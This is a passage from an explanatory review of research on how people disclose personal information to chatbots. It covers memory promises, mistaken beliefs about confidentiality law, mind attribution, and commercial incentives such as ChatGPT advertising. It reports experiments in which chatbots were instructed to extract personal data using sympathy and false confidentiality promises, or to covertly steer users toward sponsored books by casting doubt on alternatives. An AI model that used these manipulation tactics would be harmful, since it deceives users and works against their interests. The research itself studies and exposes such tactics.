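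One person interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), a study of people who use chatbots as companions, had been let down both when a chatbot remembered too much and when it remembered too little. They had deliberately opened "a new conversation" and didn't want an earlier personal problem brought into it. While making an image, they had to provide instructions and materials again. The second problem may have arisen within a single chat, so it is weaker evidence about memory between chats, but it does show how annoying it is when a chatbot doesn't know something the user expects it to know.

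This mistake is hard to count because the logs don't show when someone leaves out a fact she thinks the chatbot already knows.

It is hard to predict what people will reveal when they learn that a chatbot remembers, because they have reason to hold back embarrassing details but also to supply useful ones, which they will have to explain only once. Several participants in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' study wanted memory because it would save them from repeating themselves. One thought it would bring a sense of closeness, like talking to "someone who knows you".

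### Telling people that a chatbot will forget

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) varied what a chatbot told 127 people in the United States about its memory. Each person had two short chats, about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a "friendly stranger" that wouldn't remember what they shared, and to the others as a "friendly companion" that would remember and get to know them. It asked about hobbies and tastes in one chat, and about loneliness and lost relationships in the other. Half of each group got the emotional questions first.

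The promise to forget made people more comfortable only when the emotional questions came first. In that case, people who talked to the stranger rated their comfort at 5.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.20 for those who talked to the companion. When the emotional questions came second, after a chat about topics like books and cooking, the difference was small and not statistically significant. By then, people who talked to the companion were enjoying the conversation more.

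Some participants gave the explanations that the mistaken-belief account predicts. One wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info" ("YOLO'd", from "you only live once", means "took a risk"). Another, who had talked to the companion, kept some answers vague.

However, people who feel more comfortable don't necessarily reveal more. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how honest they said they had been or in how much they wrote. Honesty ratings averaged about 6.5 out of 7 in both groups, which left little room for a difference. People did give the stranger longer answers to the emotional questions, averaging 86 words against 73, but in a study of this size that gap could be due to chance. The researchers didn't read the answers, so they can't tell whether either group revealed more sensitive things.

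The two chatbots also differed in more than memory. The stranger promised to stay free of prior judgement, while the companion promised to get to know the person and displayed the earlier chat above the second one. Any of these differences could have affected how comfortable people felt. The study also had no group whose chatbot said nothing about memory, so the promise to forget may have relaxed people, or the promise to remember may have put them off.

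The chatbot's promise not to save the conversation may have led some participants to expect sensitive questions. One participant noticed the promise and was then surprised to get broad questions that touched on nothing secret.

The stranger also made two promises that Cox and colleagues didn't separate. It said it wouldn't remember the conversation, which is about what the chatbot can use later, and that it wouldn't keep a log, which is about what is stored on a server. The second promise was false, because the researchers logged every message to fix technical problems and count words. Participants who relied on it were in much the same position as a user who thinks deleting a chat removes every copy.

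Cox and colleagues also found that people who believed more strongly that chatbots can be intelligent wrote less, by about seven words for each point on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that these people trusted the chatbot to fill in what they left out, which would be similar to the cold-remedy mistake. But this is only a correlation, and these people may write more briefly in general.

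The causal evidence is limited. This experiment gives some reason to think that a promise to forget can make a first emotional conversation more comfortable, but it doesn't show that people reveal more because of it. A better test would keep the chatbot's manner the same, make separate promises about memory and logs, and count the sensitive facts people reveal.

### When the chatbot does remember

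*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied a chatbot's memory and left people to draw their own conclusions about what it remembered. The researchers analysed data from 992 people who talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire that participants had filled in beforehand for another, and neither for a control group. The researchers told the chatbot not to say that it had the summaries or the profile.

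People in the memory and control groups reported disclosing about the same amount. But the number of personal details in their messages averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052 after correction), though the number also rose faster over the five days in the memory group. If the effect is real, people revealed slightly more to a chatbot that remembered them, perhaps without noticing, which would suggest that being remembered didn't mainly make them cautious.

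People in the memory group noticed that the chatbot's replies were more personal. This may have changed their beliefs about its memory, but the replies themselves were also different, and a reply that mentions yesterday's argument with your sister can invite more detail. The chatbot's instructions also differed between the groups. After the first session, when the chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on, the memory group was already less inclined to take its advice than the control group, and the researchers think the instructions may explain this. The instructions could have affected disclosure too, so the small difference in personal details can't be attributed to what people believed.

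*Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) describes a study that followed people over repeated conversations and measured how much they felt the chatbot remembered them. People who felt more remembered in one session tended to disclose more deeply in the next, and deeper disclosure in turn predicted a stronger sense of being remembered. Because the study tracked the order of these changes, it is more informative than a single survey. But growing fond of a chatbot may lead people both to give it more credit for remembering and to tell it more.

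*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), an experiment with simulated users, suggests a mechanism. Memory increased disclosure only after the chatbot had responded, through details carried forward from earlier sessions. When the researchers removed only the mentions of remembered details from individual replies and regenerated the next user message, most of the effect disappeared.

A simulated user has no job to lose, so real people may behave differently. If they behave similarly, a chatbot that asks the woman how her new epilepsy drug is working may get her to say more about it, even if she knows exactly what the company stores. She would then seem to be saying more because the question showed interest in her, as she might with a person, than because she misunderstood what the chatbot remembers.

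## Do people reveal more to a chatbot they see as caring or confidential?

When a chatbot asks the woman with epilepsy how her new drug is working, she may answer because it seems to care about her, because she thinks it won't look down on her, or because she assumes it has to keep her secrets, as her neurologist does. These beliefs, which could all be called "trust", rest on different ideas of what the chatbot is. She has to see it as something like a person to think that it cares, and as a machine to think that it can't judge her. Neither view implies that it must keep her secrets, because that duty belongs to certain professions and organisations.

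The beliefs can therefore work against each other. A warmer manner may make a chatbot seem more caring, but also more capable of disapproval. A false belief about confidentiality is also easier to correct than one about caring, because one sentence about the law would be enough, whereas there is no agreed test for whether a chatbot cares.

### A duty of secrecy that isn't there

In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month. Seven believed that HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, protected their chats. One thought the chatbot would have the relevant "procedures and laws" because it could draw on so much research. A woman who had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists assumed that the ChatGPT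 terms she had accepted included a similar agreement. Another participant expected the same protection from a chatbot as from a counsellor because the information was just as sensitive.

The researchers conclude that participants mistook humanlike empathy for humanlike accountability. This may be partly right, since participants often described their chatbots as personal or non-judgemental. But none of the three people above mentioned empathy when they explained what they expected of the law. They reasoned from the topic of the conversation, the chatbot's knowledge or their experience of therapy, so they could have made the same mistake about a chatbot that seemed cold.

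HIPAA protects health information only when it is held by health insurers, most doctors, hospitals and pharmacies, the clearing houses that process their claims, or contractors that handle the data for them. Kwesi and colleagues point out that most chatbot services are not on this list. The law therefore covers the woman's diagnosis in her neurologist's files, but generally not the same diagnosis when she types it into her own ChatGPT account. If her clinic hired a company to run a chatbot for patients, HIPAA would normally cover their conversations with it.

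Other laws provide some of the missing protection. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks its privacy promises. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, restricts what businesses outside HIPAA can do with health data. Neither protection holds a chatbot's operator to a therapist's professional duty of confidentiality.

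Seven of the participants were therefore wrong about the law, but the interviews can't show that this made them more open, because Kwesi and colleagues don't compare what these seven revealed with what the other 14 revealed. People who expected no protection also confided in chatbots. One woman doubted that any law protected her data and thought the risk might be greater than with a therapist, but she kept using chatbots for support, and none of the 21 participants wanted to stop.

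Many participants had reasons to confide that had nothing to do with the law. About half said professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One, a student with a part-time job, had wanted a counsellor but couldn't pay for one. Eleven participants took no precautions with what they typed. Seven of these recognised possible harms but thought immediate relief mattered more, and five felt that protecting themselves was pointless. This is what the constrained-choice explanation predicts. Five also hoped their data would improve the chatbot for other people, which doesn't fit neatly with any of the three explanations.

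Some participants also considered emotional information less risky than financial information. One man was embarrassed about his weight and didn't want to burden his wife with it, but when he thought about hackers, he worried about his credit card. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability". People can easily imagine what a thief would do with a card number, but find it harder to imagine how anyone could use an account of their anxieties against them. Someone who thinks this way may confide in a chatbot even if she doesn't believe it is confidential, because she doesn't think the information needs protecting.

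The other ten participants tried to protect themselves, mostly by leaving out names, dates and other identifying details. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. These precautions may hide less than people expect, because a reader can infer things the writer never states.

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model could work out about a person from a conversation. They took 240 profiles from a national health survey and had one LLM play each person in a chat with another LLM. They told the LLM playing the person to speak briefly and to treat personal information as private by default. A separate model then read the conversations and tried to recover 21 facts about each person, such as age, occupation and severity of depression.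 It could recover between 33% and 41% of a profile. When it guessed, its first answer was right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health.

That last result is not very surprising, because the simulated users had come to talk about their mental health. Real people may also be better than an LLM at withholding information. But the exposure was not concentrated in long conversations or among the most distressed users, so keeping a chat short may not protect people much.

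### A listener that can't judge

One of the women Kwesi and colleagues interviewed felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because "it's not gonna judge me". She could feel this way just by believing that nobody was there, without having to see the chatbot as a friend or therapist.

Experiments on this idea began before LLM chatbots. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people answer health-screening questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer and others that a person was. According to *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being*, participants who thought they were dealing with a machine were more willing to share personal information. They also reported less fear of disclosing and less effort to make a good impression, and showed sadness more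 openly.

This experiment is better evidence than an interview because the researchers varied what people believed. However, participants who thought a person was operating the interviewer had reason to think that person would hear their secrets. They may have feared being judged on the spot, or worried about what the operator would remember and repeat. The experiment shows that people are more open when they believe they are talking to a machine, but not whether this is because they worry less about judgement or about confidentiality.

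Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, asked 160 people to book a flight with the help of an online agent, and found that people were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human. Participants who already believed strongly that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people were more willing to disclose to the machine than those who didn't, but the two groups were equally willing to disclose to the human.

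Fear of judgement can't explain this result, because a credit card number isn't embarrassing. The participants may have reasoned that a machine doesn't gossip or steal. That is reasonable to think about a program, but it leaves out the company that runs it, much like the "agent" picture of ChatGPT in the earlier interviews. The woman with epilepsy may be right that the chatbot won't gossip about her but wrong about who can read the chat.

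Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) studied how people felt after telling a partner about either their feelings or plain facts. The researchers described the partner as a chatbot or a person, but it was always a person. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the 98 participants got as much emotional and psychological benefit from confiding in the supposed chatbot as in the human. Whether they talked about feelings or facts mattered more. The study therefore gives no reason to think that people must believe their listener is human to feel better. But the supposed chatbot replied with a person's understanding, which no chatbot of 2018 could have matched.

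All three experiments compared a machine with a person, so they don't show whether people reveal more to one chatbot than another because it seems more caring. Today's users, though, are usually choosing between chatbots or deciding how much to tell the one they have.

### Chatbots that set out to collect personal details

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of chatbots with different manners. Three of the four types of chatbot had instructions to collect personal details. Each of the 502 participants, mainly from the UK, the rest of Europe and the US, talked to one chatbot about any topic they liked. The researchers told them beforehand only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards, they explained its full purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

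| Approach | What the chatbot did | Personal details collected | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Chatted as usual | Fewest | Low risk |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal details | Most, level with the user-benefit approach | Risky, intrusive and less trustworthy than the harmless chatbot |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | Most, level with the direct approach | Much the same as the direct approach |
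| Reciprocal | Helped, offered sympathy and other people's stories, promised confidentiality, then asked | More than harmless, fewer than the other two | Least risky of the three that collected data, and as trustworthy as the harmless chatbot |

Zhan and colleagues also asked people to fill in a form before chatting, in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% of them disclosed anything on the form, and only 6% answered everything. By contrast, over 90% of people disclosed something to the data-collecting chatbots, and more than 80% responded to every request.

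A form differs from a conversation in more than how caring it seems. People can see everything a form asks for at once and can skip it without being rude. In a chat, the questions come one at a time, often after the chatbot has done something useful. The direct chatbot was not designed to be sympathetic, but it still collected far more than the form did, so much of the difference may come from being asked in a conversation.

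The same caution applies to comparisons with the harmless chatbot, which rarely asked for personal details in about 85% of its conversations. People may have revealed more to the reciprocal chatbot mainly because it asked them to. Comparing the reciprocal chatbot with the user-benefit one is a fairer test of sympathy, because the three data-collecting chatbots asked about equally often and these two were both designed to help before they asked. The reciprocal chatbot, which was the sympathetic one, collected less than the user-benefit chatbot.

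The reciprocal chatbot probably collected more accurate details. Participants said they had given more false and incomplete details to the direct and user-benefit chatbots. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, either by comparing their chats with their records on Prolific, the recruitment site, or by spotting obvious inventions. Of these, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit one, four to the reciprocal one and three to the harmless one. One participant who gave a false name added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons". A simple count of personal details includes false ones, so it overstates the reciprocal chatbot's disadvantage.

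One participant felt "like I was being interrogated" by the direct chatbot's questions, while users of the reciprocal chatbot described it as supportive and natural.

The reciprocal chatbot's questions also followed more closely from what people had just told it, while a user-benefit chatbot asked someone who wanted career advice for their name and age. So some of the reciprocal chatbot's advantage may have come from asking relevant questions rather than from seeming to care. A few people, including one who told it "You're just an AI", disliked its attempts at empathy.

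The reciprocal chatbot appealed to all three beliefs in this section by offering sympathy, avoiding judgement and promising confidentiality. The main difficulty is that nobody can tell which of these made it seem safe. The confidentiality promise alone might have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to test each feature on a different group and have every chatbot ask the same questions.

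People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. The trial is therefore better evidence of how a chatbot can build up a profile than of how it might draw out a painful secret. Reciprocity also doesn't always work as well as it did in Moon's experiment. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites a chatbot whose deeply personal disclosures failed to create intimacy.

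### Sympathy that users know is simulated

People may confide more in a chatbot that seems caring even if they don't believe it has feelings for them. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Almost all of them regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, but almost all also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. Some had told a chatbot about grief or trauma.

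The researchers asked participants what they meant by empathy and sorted the answers into five components: understanding someone, feeling what they feel, caring about them, expressing support and helping. Most participants thought that chatbots could not share feelings or care. But they thought chatbots could understand, and they valued the support and advice chatbots gave. One person felt "seen and understood" when a chatbot identified reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned. Another often talked about their father's death with a chatbot, which remembered earlier conversations and told them that their feelings made sense.

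These people did not need to believe that the chatbot cared in order to open up to it. They may have responded to kind words out of habit, as Nass and Moon would predict, or they may have thought the chatbot understood their situation and could give better advice if it knew more. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, but they are evidence against the idea that people open up only because they mistake simulated concern for real concern.

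Some participants saw the chatbot's lack of real feeling as an advantage. One said they could tell ChatGPT more than they could tell a person because they would not be embarrassed in front of a computer program. But another was drawn to the "human" element and said they would be less open about their trauma if the chatbot seemed fake or robotic. Making the chatbot more humanlike might therefore lead the second participant to reveal more and the first to reveal less.

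Sympathy could also put people off. When a chatbot failed at a task and then acknowledged how frustrated the user must be, a few participants felt it was managing their reaction instead of fixing the problem. One said this made them less open.

A few participants connected empathy with confidentiality, as Kwesi and colleagues had suggested people do. One used Flourish, a chatbot they saw as meant to be empathic, and assumed that its creators would make users' security a high priority. The same person expected ChatGPT to use their conversations for training, and was less willing to give it deeply personal details. They based their assumption about Flourish's creators on the product's purpose rather than on kind replies, and such an assumption may or may not be true of any particular company.

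Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already experienced a chatbot as empathic, and all 21 had used one for therapy or companionship. People who find a chatbot's sympathy irritating would probably have described different experiences. The findings also rely on participants' accounts of their own past behaviour. The subject of a conversation may affect both how much someone reveals and how much sympathy the chatbot expresses, as when someone talks about a bereavement.

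### Believing that a chatbot has a mind

Mind attribution means crediting a chatbot with mental capacities. It is broader than the belief that a chatbot cares, because someone can think a chatbot reasons and remembers without thinking it feels anything. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short video could change such beliefs and whether the change affected what people did.

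In November 2024, 470 American adults watched one of three videos or none. The videos were less than five minutes long and shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how LLMs learn from data. The rest of the first video presented LLMs as machines by explaining how they generate text. The second presented them as tools by describing what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much LLMs had each of 40 capacities.

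People who had seen the companion video rated LLMs' capacities higher, averaging 2.76 compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They credited LLMs with more emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and more cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), but not with more bodily capacities, such as feeling tired. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so people weren't just repeating what they had heard. Even after the companion video, most people thought LLMs had little emotional life.

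People who had seen the companion video believed more strongly that chatbots have minds, but trusted what LLMs produced less, than people who had seen the tool video.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and got the same effect on beliefs. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. According to one answer, people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but diving there was also completely banned.

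Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had seen made no significant difference overall. The machine video made people somewhat more alert to contradictions. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. The companion video changed people's beliefs about LLMs but did not make them rely on Theta more.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separated beliefs about feeling from beliefs about intelligence. They asked 410 American adults to rate how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states, such as happiness, guilt, planning and reasoning. In another part of the study, participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, were shown an answer described as ChatGPT's, and could then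 change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier.

Most participants (57%) gave ChatGPT at least some chance of being conscious, although the median rating was only 6 out of 100. The researchers found strong evidence that people who gave higher ratings were not more likely to take its advice, and only weak evidence that they were less likely to. But people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice considerably more often.

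Participants who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but their choices did not show that they followed its advice more. Researchers who asked only about trust could therefore have concluded that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people follow it. This evidence is correlational, though, and the stakes were low. Sympathy matters little when the task is to compare the populations of Colombia and Germany. The woman with epilepsy might give more weight to a chatbot's apparent concern when she asks whether to tell her employer.

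Neither study measured disclosure, so the evidence on influence doesn't show whether people who believe a chatbot has feelings confide in it more. People might ignore its supposed feelings when they check a fact but respond to them when they talk about a divorce.

It is also unclear what the ratings mean. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) that people can call a chatbot conscious with very different attitudes. They may be giving the answer that seems expected, playing along for fun, showing loyalty to an online community, or treating it as conscious just in case. Others sincerely believe it, and a few may be deluded. If many of the people who gave ChatGPT a high rating were only playing along, that could explain why the rating didn't predict what they did.

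### Can the belief be good for the believer?

Peters accepts the common expert view that there is little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, but argues that believing they are conscious can sometimes benefit the believer.

In a study that Peters cites, users of the companion app Replika who saw the chatbot as more conscious and humanlike had a more positive view of it and of its effect on their social lives. People may find it easier to feel understood by something they think can understand them. But people who were already getting on well with Replika may have become more willing to believe it had a mind.

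Peters is more interested in benefits to a person's ability to learn and reason, and borrows the idea of "epistemic innocence" from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. On this account, an irrational belief is innocent if it brings the believer a significant benefit of this kind and any less irrational belief that would bring the same benefit is unavailable to them. An alternative may be unavailable because the person can't grasp it, because it makes no sense given everything else they believe, or because accepting it would hurt too much.

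A newcomer to chatbots might meet both conditions. Suppose he has never come across fluent conversation without a mind behind it. An expert tells him the chatbot is only a program, but he can't see how a program could talk like that. If he accepted the expert's word, he might begin to doubt his ability to read other people. Believing the chatbot is conscious gives him a way to make sense of it and the confidence to keep exploring.

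Peters also considers lonely, bereaved or ill people who depend on a chatbot for company. Believing that it understands them may encourage them to keep telling their life story, which helps them hold on to their memories and their sense of who they are. If they gave up the belief, they could lose this help and have nothing to replace it.

Peters considers some people blameworthy because the excuse doesn't apply to them. One example is someone who could talk to friends but finds a chatbot more convenient, and who could easily accept that it is a machine but prefers not to. Another is a developer who knows how chatbots work but insists that one is conscious because this helps to sell it.

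One reply is that such beliefs may do more harm than good. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that people who falsely attribute mental states to LLMs may trust them wrongly, invest in them emotionally and perhaps neglect other people. Peters largely agrees, and accepts that the harm from a delusion may vastly outweigh any good it does. Calling a belief innocent in this sense means excusing the person who holds it, even if they would be better off without it.

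The condition that no alternative is available seems easier to challenge. Cao and colleagues' participants felt understood and comforted by chatbots that they regarded as incapable of caring. If they could get these benefits without believing that the chatbot cared, some lonely users probably could too. Peters can reply that the argument is about other people, since someone in deep distress may be unable to find comfort in what they regard as a simulation. Interviews with people who were coping without the belief can't show whether that is true.

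Even if Peters is right about some users, the argument applies only to the belief that the chatbot is conscious. A widower may need to think that a chatbot understands him, but he gains nothing from thinking that HIPAA covers what he tells it. An operator could correct him about the law without discussing whether the chatbot cares.

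## Do people assume a chatbot is on their side?

A chatbot's operator could keep a user's diagnosis secret and still use it to sell her something. Before she follows the chatbot's advice, she needs to know whose interests it puts first, as well as whether what she tells it is confidential. Many people may never ask whose interests come first, because they think of the chatbot without its operator, as Wang and colleagues' participants did with ChatGPT.

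### What loyalty would mean for a product

A chatbot's operator normally doesn't owe users the professional duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes her client, so whether the chatbot is on their side depends a lot on how the operator earns its money.

Suppose the woman with epilepsy asks which weekly pill box to buy. An operator that sells subscriptions earns the same whichever box she chooses, but it wants her to renew, so it has a reason to please her, for example by telling her she is right. An operator that sells advertising earns more if she sees or clicks on an ad. An operator that takes a share of each purchase earns the most when she buys an expensive box through the chat, and earns nothing when the chatbot tells her that her pharmacy gives pill boxes away.

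Large operators often combine these sources of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (end of August 2026) describes advertising as one part of the company's business, alongside subscriptions, services for companies and fees from software developers. OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days. In most campaigns by then, advertisers either paid per click or bid for particular outcomes, so OpenAI often has a stake in what people do after they see an ad.

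Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to define commercial influence exactly. For a user *u* in a situation *c*, it is the change in the probability that the chatbot recommends a product *x*, or that the user selects it, when somebody intervenes commercially:

P(*x* | do(π), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Here π is the intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor, and ∅ means no intervention. If a chatbot would recommend a certain pill box to 30 in 100 users like her with the instruction and 10 in 100 without it, the influence is 20 percentage points.

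The result doesn't prove whether the chatbot is loyal to her. It can be positive even when the sponsored box suits her better than the one she would otherwise have bought, and it can be zero for a chatbot that nobody has paid to favour anything but that still tells her what she wants to hear.

Qiu and Mei distinguish four levels of influence. An operator might have the chatbot name a product, describe a type of product favourably, direct the user towards an action, or, over months, shape what she wants. The later levels are harder to detect because the reply need not mention a product, and the user can't see the reply she would otherwise have received.

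### Where the ads are

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October, adults on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below a reply. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT creates an image. The more expensive plans have no ads, and people on the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. OpenAI states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its answers. By default, the model has no access to the ad below its reply.

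OpenAI does choose ads by their relevance to the current chat, as well as by what advertisers bid. With personalisation on, it can also use past chats and memories. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI doesn't allow ads near conversations about personal health, so the woman shouldn't see one under her question about epilepsy. But OpenAI doesn't say on the page whether a remembered diagnosis can affect which ads she sees in other chats.

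Qiu and Mei collected other companies' official statements as of May 2026:

| Product | Paid content | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the reply, chosen using the whole conversation | Separate, with a short text explaining why the ad is relevant |
| Google's AI Overviews (summaries above search results) | Ads above or below the summary | In some markets, ads can also appear within it |
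| Meta AI | No paid placement in replies disclosed | People's conversations may affect the ads they see on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | None in its product listings, though users can buy through the chat | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | None | Anthropic promises no sponsored links, no influence from advertisers and no unrequested product placements |

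None of these companies said it was selling changes to an answer's wording. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT's replies are not for sale therefore agrees with what OpenAI says, but has no easy way to check. Outside researchers could ask the same shopping questions on free accounts with ads on and with ads off, and compare how often each product comes up. Matching results would support OpenAI's promise about advertising, but would not rule out other reasons for favouring a partner.

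In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That might mean users had judged the separation between ads and answers to be real, or that they had hardly thought about it.

The separation is also becoming harder to picture. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that a user who clicks on certain ads can start a labelled conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. OpenAI keeps this chat apart from the original one and describes ChatGPT's own answers as independent. But both conversations take place in ChatGPT, so a user has to keep track of which one is with an adviser and which is with a seller's representative.

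### Two thousand people choose a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on what happens when the seller's aims shape the conversation itself. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real books and picked one to receive afterwards. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if sponsorship had no effect on their choices.

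One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a row. For the "placement" group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the "persuasion" group, it also had instructions to talk people into the sponsored books.

In the second experiment, both chatbots had instructions to persuade. One group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The other group's chatbot also had instructions to hide its attempts to persuade.

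| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (could be chance) |
| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

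Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the gap between the two placement groups could be due to chance. Participants whose chatbot was instructed to persuade them picked a sponsored book more than twice as often as those whose chatbot only placed it first. The effect of this instruction did not vary significantly between the five models.

The researchers compared how the chatbots described sponsored and other books. When instructed to persuade, the chatbots praised the sponsored books, linked them to the reader's tastes and wrote about 67 more words on each. They also raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. They rarely made outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had voiced more reservations about the alternatives.

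That last result is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. If the effect is real, it matters for how people judge a chatbot's loyalty. Shoppers expect a salesperson to praise the goods, but they may take a warning that a novel drags in the middle as a sign of honesty. In this experiment, the models gave such warnings mainly about books that nobody was sponsoring.

### Noticing the steering

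After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the chatbot had favoured. The detection score is the share of the named products that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero.

The 17.9% score for open persuasion is the share of people who noticed any bias (22.3%) multiplied by the average share of the products they named that were actually sponsored (80.1%). Most people noticed no bias, but those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting. When the chatbot hid its aim, fewer people noticed (14.6%), and they were right somewhat less often (68.0%).

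In the persuasion group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% reported bias, so at least 39% must have chosen a sponsored book without reporting bias. Some of them would have picked the same book even without the persuasion.

Someone who reports no bias doesn't necessarily believe that the chatbot is on her side. She may not have thought about it, or she may have assumed that any bookseller would be as enthusiastic. The group with the warning and labels scored only 35.1%, even though the researchers had told them about the promotion in advance. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. But some people may not call promotion "bias" when the seller has announced it. If so, the score understates how much people knew, perhaps in the other groups too.

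The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and label, but this difference could be chance. Going by the reported margins of error, the true effect could be anything from zero to a drop of about 12 points. The two groups also took part in separate experiments about two weeks apart. The result is therefore weak evidence that a warning does nothing, but good evidence that many people will follow a chatbot they know is promoting something.

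### Did the steering leave people worse off?

Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have been quick to take the money.

People can't have been very strongly convinced, because most in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. The test may also have made persuasion too easy. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched the reader's request, so someone steered from one suitable thriller to another lost little. An advertiser with an overpriced or unsuitable product would do more harm.

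The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. Among people who had used search, the share hardly changed. Some people evidently thought less of the book once they knew why the chatbot had recommended it. This fits the idea that they had assumed the recommendation was for their benefit, though resentment at the researchers' deception could have had the same effect.

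None of the chatbot companies in the table above say they instruct their models this way, so 61.2% is closer to what a shop could achieve with its own chatbot and does not estimate the effect of ads in ChatGPT. A Sponsored Agent most resembles the version with the warning and label, except that the user has already shown interest by clicking on an ad.

### Agreement that passes for goodwill

People can also judge loyalty by how a chatbot treats them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a human adviser on a question that had no correct answer. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with a chatbot running on ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The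 final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human adviser, at 5.64 against 4.35 out of 7. The rating combined four statements, one of which was that the adviser "was loyal to me and had motives that were in my best interest". The researchers report only the combined score, which also covers honesty, competence and effort, so it is at best indirect evidence that people saw the chatbot as loyal.

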